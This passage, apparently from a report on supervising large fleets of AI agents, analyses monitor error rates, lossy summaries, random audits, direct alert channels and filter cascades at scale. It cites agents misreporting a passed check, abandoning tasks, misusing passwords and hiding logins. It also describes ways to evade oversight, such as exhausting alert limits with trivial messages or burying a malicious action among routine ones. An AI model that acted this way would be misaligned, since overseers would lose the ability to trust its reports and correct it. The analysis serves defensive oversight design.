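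| Monitor | Hit rate, raw log | Hit rate, prepared log | False-alarm rate, raw log | False-alarm rate, prepared log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 improved most, but its false-alarm rate is still far too high for a central team. If one in ten of 1,000 daily sessions contained an important decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about 200 flags a day, and 27% of them would be correct. If only one session in 1,000 did, GLM-5.3 would raise about 160 flags, nearly all of them false. The person who assigned the task is better placed to check these flags, because they would have only a few to check and know what the agent was supposed to do.

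Sun and colleagues examined the cases in which three of the monitors, working with prepared records, had missed the decision or described it badly. In most of these cases, the monitor had the evidence but misjudged it. The relevant events were in the monitor's input in every failure on the real sessions and in 69% to 81% of failures on the other two sets. Better retrieval won't solve this problem, which resembles the trouble that Chu and Shen's readers had with a complete manual.

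Five demonstrations show what the method can achieve when it works. In one, a coding agent reported that a check of an online service had passed. When the agent used the method to review its own work, it found that the response was a stored one and that it had never contacted the service, so it corrected its claim. The researchers ran each demonstration once with the method and once without, on problems that other people had already documented, so the demonstrations don't measure how often the method helps.

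The real sessions also contain only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, but an overseer is at least as interested in decisions that nobody noticed. Even a precise citation can mislead an overseer if the log it points to is wrong, and in the Hugging Face attack the log sometimes contained falsified tool results.

### Facts that supervisors may not shorten

Some facts tend to disappear even though they are short, such as the limitations that committee chairs dropped, the withdrawal of an approval in Chu's experiments, and the Anthropic agents' decision to abandon part of their task. A company could give limitations, permissions and refusals their own fields in every report. Software would then copy those fields upward word for word, with a link to the record.

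Without such fields, compression follows whatever goal the designers had in mind. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) describes SupervisorAgent, a program that watches other agents while they work. Simple rules trigger it when an agent makes an error, seems to be repeating steps without progress, or receives a tool result longer than 3,000 characters. SupervisorAgent replaces a long result with a shorter version, and the agent continues from that.

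On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, SupervisorAgent reduced token use by 30%, counting the tokens it used itself. The success rate stayed at 51%. The average task took 321 seconds, up from 234, and nearly all the added time came from shortening long results.

Lin and colleagues warn that SupervisorAgent may leave out critical details or invent some when it shortens very long texts in this way. In one system, single tool results exceeded 200,000 characters. They accept the risk because an overfull context window does more damage, and they cite results from 30 especially long tasks, on which that system used 39% fewer tokens while its success rate remained at 47%.

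This argument is reasonable for completing tasks but not for oversight, because a success rate wouldn't change if the shortened text omitted an unauthorised login. The instructions for shortening a subagent's report require a complete answer to the request from the agent in charge. In one case, a search agent had to find out which meat was mentioned in a story on a dog-equipment company's website. SupervisorAgent cut the report to 3% of its length and kept the answer, bacon, and the sentence it came from. If the search agent had used someone else's password along the way, those instructions would have given SupervisorAgent no reason to mention it.

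The instructions for ordinary tool results are closer to what an overseer needs. They require the model to assume nothing about the agent's goal, to preserve all names, numbers, dates and identifiers, and to treat losing a key fact as worse than compressing too little. Even so, Lin and colleagues found that removing apparent clutter could harm performance. One example was the marks that show where a text has been cut off, which let an agent know that there is more to read. The statement that a monitor could read only half the logs likewise lets an overseer know that some evidence was not read.

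An oversight report could therefore have these fields:

| Field | What it should contain | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Which records the writer did not or could not read | That "no problems found" covers only half the logs |
| Permissions | Who approved which action, and whether the approval still holds | That someone withdrew the approval |
| Refusals and changes | Which part of the assignment the agent left out or altered, and why | That normal scores cover only part of the task |
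| Actions outside the assignment | What the agent did and which system it affected | That an agent opened a customer database |

Each field needs separate entries for "none found" and "not checked". An empty field could mean either, and a hurried reader will probably assume there is no problem.

Protected text quickly fills the space in higher-level reports. Suppose every agent in the company with 1,000 agents writes 50 tokens of protected text a day. A supervisor of 20 agents would have to copy 1,000 tokens, which is the entire length of its own report. If software passes on only the entries that contain something unusual, and one agent in 20 has such an entry, the human team receives 50 entries a day, which take up 2,500 of the 5,000 tokens it reads. If one agent in ten has such an entry, nothing else fits. Above a certain number of entries, the upper layers would have to receive a count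 for each kind of entry and a link to the full list.

Some indirect evidence supports separating these facts from the rest of a summary. In the compaction experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a small model used only to list the user's constraints preserved far more of them than ordinary summaries did. But nobody seems to have tested protected fields across several layers of supervisors.

They would probably fail in two ways. Agents might fill them with standard phrases, such as "results may be incomplete", until readers skip them. And an agent that hides a login, or doesn't realise it matters, can enter "none found", and the software would then copy that false statement to the top.

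### Reading records at random

None of these methods will reliably uncover a problem that every writer has overlooked. A reviewer can find one by opening records that nobody has flagged. If the company picks 2% of its agents at random each day and reads their records, an agent that misbehaves every day for 30 days is picked at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%.

A report goes up the hierarchy only after a reader finds something, and by then the reader already has the full record open. The drawback is the amount of reading. The table uses the figures from the example with 1,000 agents.

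| Agents picked per day | Reading time per day | Chance of picking an agent that misbehaves on one day | Chance if it misbehaves for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.2%) | 10 hours | 0.2% | 6% |
| 20 (2%) | 100 hours | 2% | 45% |
| 100 (10%) | 500 hours | 10% | 96% |

Reading the full records of 2% of agents would take about 13 people working full-time. Reading ten random actions from each record would take only five hours in total, but the sample would include a single login among 200 actions only 5% of the time. A language model could read the full records much more cheaply, but it would miss the same problems as the monitor that cleared them if the two share blind spots.

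The percentages also assume that readers recognise misconduct when they see it. Participants in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed about 40% of the silent defects. If auditors recognised the same share of misconduct, independently each time, the chance of finding the agent within 30 days would drop from 45% to 21%.

Random reading is a poor way to catch one agent that uses a password once, but it works much better for common problems. If ten agents misbehave for 30 days, reading a random 2% of agents each day gives a more than 99% chance of picking at least one of them.

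A company can read more records from the agents that could do the most harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents have access to customer data, and they get half of the 20 daily audits. The chance that a given agent in this group is audited within 30 days rises to 96%, while the chance for each of the other agents falls to about 28%. The company should still choose at random within each group, and only after the day's work is done, so that no agent can know in advance whether someone will read its record.

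Perhaps the greater value of random audits is that they estimate how much the filters miss. Suppose a monitor flags 11 agents a day, reviewers confirm about 0.9 of these flags on average, and the company believes that the monitor has a hit rate of 90%. Auditors then read 20 unflagged records a day for 50 days, or 1,000 in total, and find two cases of misconduct. This suggests that about two of the 989 unflagged agents misbehave each day. The hit rate would then be

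0.9 / (0.9 + 2) ≈ 31%.

Two cases give only a rough estimate of this hit rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 79%. Even so, 90% looks too optimistic.

A clean audit is much less informative. If the 1,000 records contain no misconduct, the monitor could still be missing up to about three cases a day, at 95% confidence. If the monitor really does catch 90% of cases, it misses one every ten days, and auditors reading 20 records a day would find one of these about every 500 days. They would therefore need years of random reading to confirm that a filter is good, though they could detect a bad one fairly quickly.

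Estimates are easier when events are common. Investigators at OpenAI could use only 100 random messages to check how complete their records were, because each message could serve as a test.

Sumers and colleagues say people can't simply read unflagged traffic at a company like Anthropic because doing so could violate users' privacy and because there is too much of it. The volume prevents people from reading everything, but they could still read a small sample. Privacy is a more serious obstacle, even for a company that audits only its own agents, since their logs can contain customers' data. Auditors would need rules about what they may open and what they may pass on.

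### Warnings that skip the layers

A problem that someone has noticed may still not reach the top. If three layers each pass on 80% of real warnings, only about half arrive. The British management theorist Stafford Beer wanted a separate path for such warnings. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), he called the messages on this path algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. They are meant to alert the top of an organisation without a detailed report, much as pain alerts a person.

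A 50-token message could alert the human team directly by naming the AI agent, describing the action and linking to the log. The ordinary report would still go up through the layers, but the alert wouldn't depend on the supervisors' judgement. Both the agents and the monitors that read their records should be able to send these alerts, since a misbehaving agent has little reason to report itself.

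It is uncertain how often agents would use a direct channel for alerting a human. The few that considered alerting one during the Hugging Face attack didn't, partly because they saw no easy way to do it or thought reporting wasn't their task. A direct channel would remove the first obstacle, and an instruction to report might remove the second. No experiment has yet shown how often agents would then send justified or needless warnings.

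Needless warnings are the main danger. If each of 1,000 agents sends one every 100 days, the team gets ten a day, which is its whole review budget in the earlier example. Warnings may also arrive all at once, because agents that run on the same model tend to misunderstand the same things. One unclear instruction could produce 300 messages in a morning, and the team could miss a report of a stolen password among them.

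Several rules could keep the channel usable, but each has a price:

- The company can restrict the channel to a few clearly defined events, such as the use of a password from outside the assignment. This excludes new kinds of problems, which the layers below are also most likely to misjudge.
- Software can combine messages about the same event into one entry with a count and a list of agents. If it groups them too broadly, the stolen password may end up in a group called "access questions".
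- A daily limit protects the reviewers' time, but an agent that wants to hide something could use up the limit with trivial messages. A separate limit for each agent makes this harder.
- The lowest supervisor can get a short time to resolve the matter before the message goes to the top.

A version of this last rule appeared in Cybersyn, a system Beer helped design in the early 1970s to manage Chile's state-owned factories. When a factory's figures moved outside their normal range, its managers were to have a set time to correct the problem before the alarm went to the next level.

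Suppose that, with a delay, the lowest supervisors close nine of the ten needless messages each day but also 20% of the real warnings. The human team would then get one needless message a day and 80% of the real warnings, compared with 51% through three layers, because only one supervisor could stop each warning.

However, the delay could stop an important alert from reaching the top. Under such a rule, the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue might have closed the alert. The software should therefore list every closed message with the reason for closing it, so that auditors can include some of these messages in their random sample. When a message does reach the top, someone on duty needs the authority to pause an agent without first consulting the supervisors it bypassed.

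## What happens when the number of agents grows

Most examples so far have involved 1,000 agents, but some companies already run far more. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Copying an agent is easier than training a reviewer, so the number of agents will probably grow faster than the number of cases people can examine.

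### 100,000 agents and 20 reviews a day

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, one of them is harmful, and people can properly review 20 cases a day. These numbers are illustrative.

A first filter checks every agent once a day, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 1,000 of the 99,999 harmless agents. If it also flags the harmful one, the queue holds 1,001 cases, and reviewers who pick 20 at random have a 2% chance of picking the right one. The harmful agent is in the queue only 90% of the time, so the overall chance that a person reviews it is

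0.9 × 20/1,001 ≈ 1.8%.

The company then adds a second filter, which reads only the flagged cases. It passes on 80% of the real cases and 2% of the first filter's false alarms. About 20 false alarms remain, and there is a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) that the harmful agent is still in the queue. People can now review nearly everything that reaches them, so the chance that they review the harmful agent rises to about 70%. (Allowing for daily variation in the number of false alarms lowers this to about 66%.) With the first filter alone, the company would need roughly 760 reviews a day to do as well.

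No review budget can raise the chance above 72%, because in the other 28% of cases one of the filters has already dropped the harmful agent.

The second filter helps this much only if it catches the first one's mistakes, which it often won't if both run on similar models. Suppose it passes on 20% of the false alarms as a result.

| Arrangement | Chance that the harmful agent reaches the queue | False alarms in the queue | Chance that a person reviews the harmful agent |
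|---|---|---|---|
| First filter only | 90% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Second filter that passes 2% of false alarms | 72% | 20 | 70% |
| Second filter that passes 20% of false alarms | 72% | 200 | 7% |

A second filter that resembles the first would probably also agree with it about real cases, and so pass on more than 80% of them. But even if it passed on every one, the chance would rise only from 7% to 9%.

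If the first filter produces scores, people can use the 20 reviews on the highest-scoring agents, which is better than picking cases at random. Under the assumptions used earlier for a monitor with these error rates, the harmful agent would be among the top 20 about 53% of the time, without any second filter. With 1,000 agents it would be there 94% of the time, and with a million, 31%. Ranking therefore works much better than flagging as the number of agents grows. However, this result depends on the highest scores among harmless agents, which are the hardest to predict. For example, thirty harmless agents with a strange but legitimate assignment could fill all 20 places every day.

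Anthropic uses a similar cascade. Mint reports that a monitor checks every agent action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000 during August. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, which escalates about 50 of the highest-priority ones to people. The example's review budget is therefore not unrealistically small. Anthropic's second stage has a harder task than the example's, since only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person. These counts don't show how many real problems were among the flagged transcripts that people didn't see.

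### When harm grows along with the agents

The calculation assumed one harmful agent, regardless of the total number. That might be right when an outside attacker has taken over a single agent, but other harms become more common as the company adds agents. If one in 1,000 agents misuses a password each day because the model sometimes makes errors about its permissions, a company with 100,000 agents has 100 such cases a day.

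With 100 harmful agents, the first filter flags 90 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones. The better version of the second filter passes on 72 of the harmful agents and 20 harmless ones. People review 20 of these 92, chosen at random.

| | One harmful agent | 100 harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are real after the first filter | 0.1% | 8% |
| Share of flags that are real after the second filter | 3% | 78% |
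| Harmful agents that people review per day | 0.7 | 16 |
| Chance that people review any given harmful agent | 70% | 16% |
| The same chance if both filters were perfect | 100% | 20% |

When only one agent is harmful, false alarms are the obstacle. If the number of agents grows tenfold, the combined false-alarm rate has to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the review queue the same length. Spending on more accurate filters, filters with different blind spots, or better ranking can be fully effective, because a single review is enough once the right case is at the top of the queue.

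When 100 agents are harmful, most cases that reach people are real, and the reviewers run out of time. Perfect filters would raise the share of harmful cases they review only from 16% to 20%. With a million agents, 1,000 of them harmful, that share could not exceed 2%. But the company learns on the first day that agents are misusing passwords, and 16 reviewed cases may be enough to show why. It can then remove passwords from configuration files or correct the instruction that confused the model, which also deals with the 84 unreviewed cases. If the cases have no common cause, this won't work, and the company needs automatic safeguards or a review budget that grows with the number of agents.

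Random sampling also works well when the number of harmful agents grows in proportion to the total. If 1 in 1,000 agents is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 agents' records will include about five cases, whether the company has 100,000 agents or a million. But if only one agent is harmful, the chance that the sample includes it falls from 5% with 100,000 agents to 0.5% with a million.

A company usually faces both kinds at once and can't be sure which kind a new warning is. If it puts all its reviewers on the common problem because there are so many real cases, the rare one waits. It could instead treat repeated cases with the same cause as one case after the first few, leaving most of the 20 reviews for anything unfamiliar.

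Some harms may grow faster than the number of agents because they arise from interactions between agents. A thousand agents form about 500,000 pairs, and 100,000 agents form about 5 billion. Reid and colleagues warn that activity compounds in this way as agents are added. But not every pair interacts, and a supervisor may not need to watch every agent. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) showed that a simple distributed method could detect every failure of teamwork, with no false alarms, by monitoring only certain key agents. This result covers coordination failures, so it does not help detect an agent that does its part of the teamwork correctly but also misuses a password.

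### Four ways to absorb growth

The company with 1,000 agents had two layers of supervisors, with spans of 20 and 10, and a human team that read five reports a day. If the company grows to 100,000 agents, it can change the spans, the number of layers, the length of reports or the amount of human review. The table assumes that every supervisor reports once a day and, where the spans stay the same, passes on 80% of real warnings.

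| Change | Reading load | Delay | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spans: 93, 46 and 23 in place of 20, 10 and 5 | About 4.6 times as much for every reader | Still two layers, but each takes longer to read its reports | Each report gets less attention |
| Two more layers, each with a span of 10 | Unchanged for each reader | Up to two more days | 41% of warnings reach the team (0.8⁴), down from 64% (0.8²) |
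| The same wider spans, with reports of 215 tokens in place of 1,000 | Unchanged | Unchanged | More facts disappear before anyone above can judge them |
| More human review of flagged cases | 50 times as many reviews to cover all 1,001 flags | Short if staff keep up, otherwise a growing backlog | Up to 90% of harmful agents reviewed, the first filter's limit |

How wide a span can get depends on how much attention each agent requires. An old rule from robotics, which Olson and Wood proposed and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes, puts the best number of robots per person at roughly

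time a robot can work alone / time each interaction takes.

If an agent works alone for an hour and then needs three minutes of a supervisor's time, the supervisor can handle about 20. A supervisor with 93 agents would have about 39 seconds per hour for each. In Olson and Wood's tests with simulated robots searching an area, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though they expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

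More recent trials seem much more encouraging. In research funded by the US defence agency DARPA, single commanders managed swarms of more than 100 ground and aerial robots. IEEE Spectrum reports that the commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly demanding exercise. According to Oregon State University, they selected a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does, without steering individual robots. Being able to direct 100 machines doesn't mean a person would notice one of them doing something it shouldn't. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) is more cautious about wide spans of control, and says greater autonomy can widen the span and shorten the time left to intervene.

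Adding layers keeps everyone's reading manageable, so it is the easiest change to adopt, and the information it loses is the easiest to underestimate. The human team still reads 5,000 tokens a day, but these now cover 20 million actions, or 4,000 actions per token. Shortening reports also keeps reading manageable but loses information in a similar way, because an agent with only 215 tokens, or about 160 words, is even more likely to leave out the login.

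Of the four, only more human review adds judgement at the end of the process. Many operators already rely on it. Wang and colleagues' study of long-running agents cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. But extra reviews require extra reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when the same person gets more cases. A language model scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and the software sent any action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a certain number of cases. Each further case lowered reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

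With a capacity of 25 cases, the safest threshold sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was sent. In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that escalated 88% of them, and never against one that escalated 26%. The second policy began to fail at about 100 routine actions.

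A growing company produces such a flood without any attacker. But Turan says he assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it on people, and the curve can't be right for very long queues. If reliability never fell below 20%, a reviewer who clicked through all 1,001 flags would catch more than a reviewer who read 20 of them properly. Nobody knows how reliable real reviewers are after several hundred cases, but 20% seems optimistic.

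There is a little evidence that having people review selected cases works better than spreading their attention evenly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study of covert misbehaviour in which escalating selected cases to people improved the hit rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The book recommends this approach for software teams, though its author has not measured how much reviewer time it saves.

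None of the four changes alone is enough for a hundredfold increase in agents. Given the earlier calculation, a sharper second filter or a better ranking looks like the right first step, because either reduces the reading load without adding layers of supervision. A company would then have each supervisor oversee more agents where reports are uniform, and add layers only once supervisors can no longer keep up.

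### Ray's model of team size

How many agents a supervisor should have is also an economic question. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, treats it as one of pay and measurement. A system designer runs a team of n identical agents that respond to rewards. Each agent chooses how much effort, such as computing resources, to spend, and effort becomes more expensive the more it spends. The designer can't observe individual effort, only a noisy measure of the team's total output:

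y = total effort + noise, where the noise has variance G(n)σ².

G(n) rises faster than the team grows, so large teams are disproportionately hard to measure. Each agent receives a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on y, and dislikes variation in what it receives. Ray suggests that a very low payoff could exhaust an AI agent's budget and shut it down.

A larger team produces more, but its noisier measure makes bonuses riskier and weakens them. The best team size satisfies

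nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²),

where r is the agents' aversion to risk, c the cost of effort and G′ the slope of G. Suppose G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 0.01. The best team then has ten agents. If measurement becomes noisier and σ² quadruples, it has five. The best bonus is the same in both cases, at half the value of what the agent produces. Ray calls this invariance: when G is a power of n, the designer should respond to a noisier environment by changing the size of the team and leaving the rewards alone.

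Ray then adds a supervisor that spends resources m on monitoring, which reduces the variance to G(n)σ²/m. The supervisor also receives a bonus based on the team's measured output, so it has its own incentive to measure accurately. The best team is larger when monitoring is cheaper for the supervisor, and smaller when output is harder to measure. A supervisor is worth hiring at intermediate levels of noise, because a fixed monitoring program is enough when there is little noise, and motivating the supervisor costs too much when there is a lot.

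The model also implies that the best supervisors should manage the best workers, because good monitoring is worth most when it lets the most productive agents form a large team. Ray states this implication without a separate proof, but it follows from his profit formula when G is a power of n. With G(n) = n², profit is proportional to 1/(c³k), where k is the supervisor's cost of monitoring. Suppose there are two supervisors and two types of worker, and in each pair one has twice the costs of the other. Total profit is then 70% higher when the better supervisor manages the better workers than when the assignments are swapped.

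This result concerns output, which a borrowed password barely changes, so the supervisor in the model would gain nothing by finding it. Ray interprets high risk aversion as a preference for safety, in the sense of steady payoffs, and finds that it leads to smaller teams and less monitoring, because small teams need less of it. He lists actual AI safety among the things his model leaves out.

For rare harm, the best allocation of supervisors depends on where the harm occurs. Suppose a strong supervisor catches 90% of misconduct and a weak one 60%, and that in a year there is one case among the most capable agents and ten among the less capable ones. Assigning the strong supervisor to the most capable agents catches 6.9 of the 11 cases on average, while the reverse catches 9.6. But if the capable agents have access to customer data and their one case does 20 times as much damage as any of the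 others, the first assignment prevents more damage. A company should therefore put its strongest supervisors where seriously harmful misconduct is most likely and where a strong supervisor makes the most difference.

That will often be with the most capable agents, because companies tend to give them the most access. However, the strongest supervisor may well run on the same model as those agents and so could share their blind spots. A slightly weaker supervisor from another company might be better for detecting rare harm.

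### What to measure as the system grows

A company can grow beyond what it is able to oversee without noticing. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can begin long before any visible failure. An operator would therefore need to track a few quantities from the start.

If each agent produces one record a day and someone reads 20 of them in full, the share read falls from 2% to 0.02% as the company grows from 1,000 agents to 100,000. The operator should count what people read separately from what models read. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action, while people see only about 50 transcripts a week from the system that reviews the work afterwards.

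Random audits of unflagged records show how much the filters miss, but as the number of agents grows, the same clean audit result allows for more missed cases. In the company with 1,000 agents, the filters could still have been missing up to about three cases a day after 1,000 audits without a finding. With 100,000 agents, they could be missing up to about 300. An operator that reports only the rate of misconduct found in audits would see no change.

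Agreement between layers is harder to interpret. If a second layer confirms 99% of the first layer's decisions, as the program chairs did in the peer-review test, it is probably adding little. In the calculation with two filters, the operator could tell a good second filter from a poor one because the queue would hold about 20 cases with the good one and about 200 with the poor one. The operator loses this sign if the software adjusts its threshold until exactly 20 cases come through. Planting known cases of misconduct and recording which layer drops them is then more useful, although planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

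The last quantity is the time from the first signal to a decision. Wang and colleagues include detection delay among the useful measures of human oversight, and Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has proposed publishing how much agent activity it monitors, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something. The measured delay depends on which event counts as the first signal. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests within six hours of the 19 July alert, but nearly eight weeks after a team first saw the agents' message board. An operator can usually find the earlier date only by searching its records after an incident, so it has to keep records long enough to cover the whole delay.
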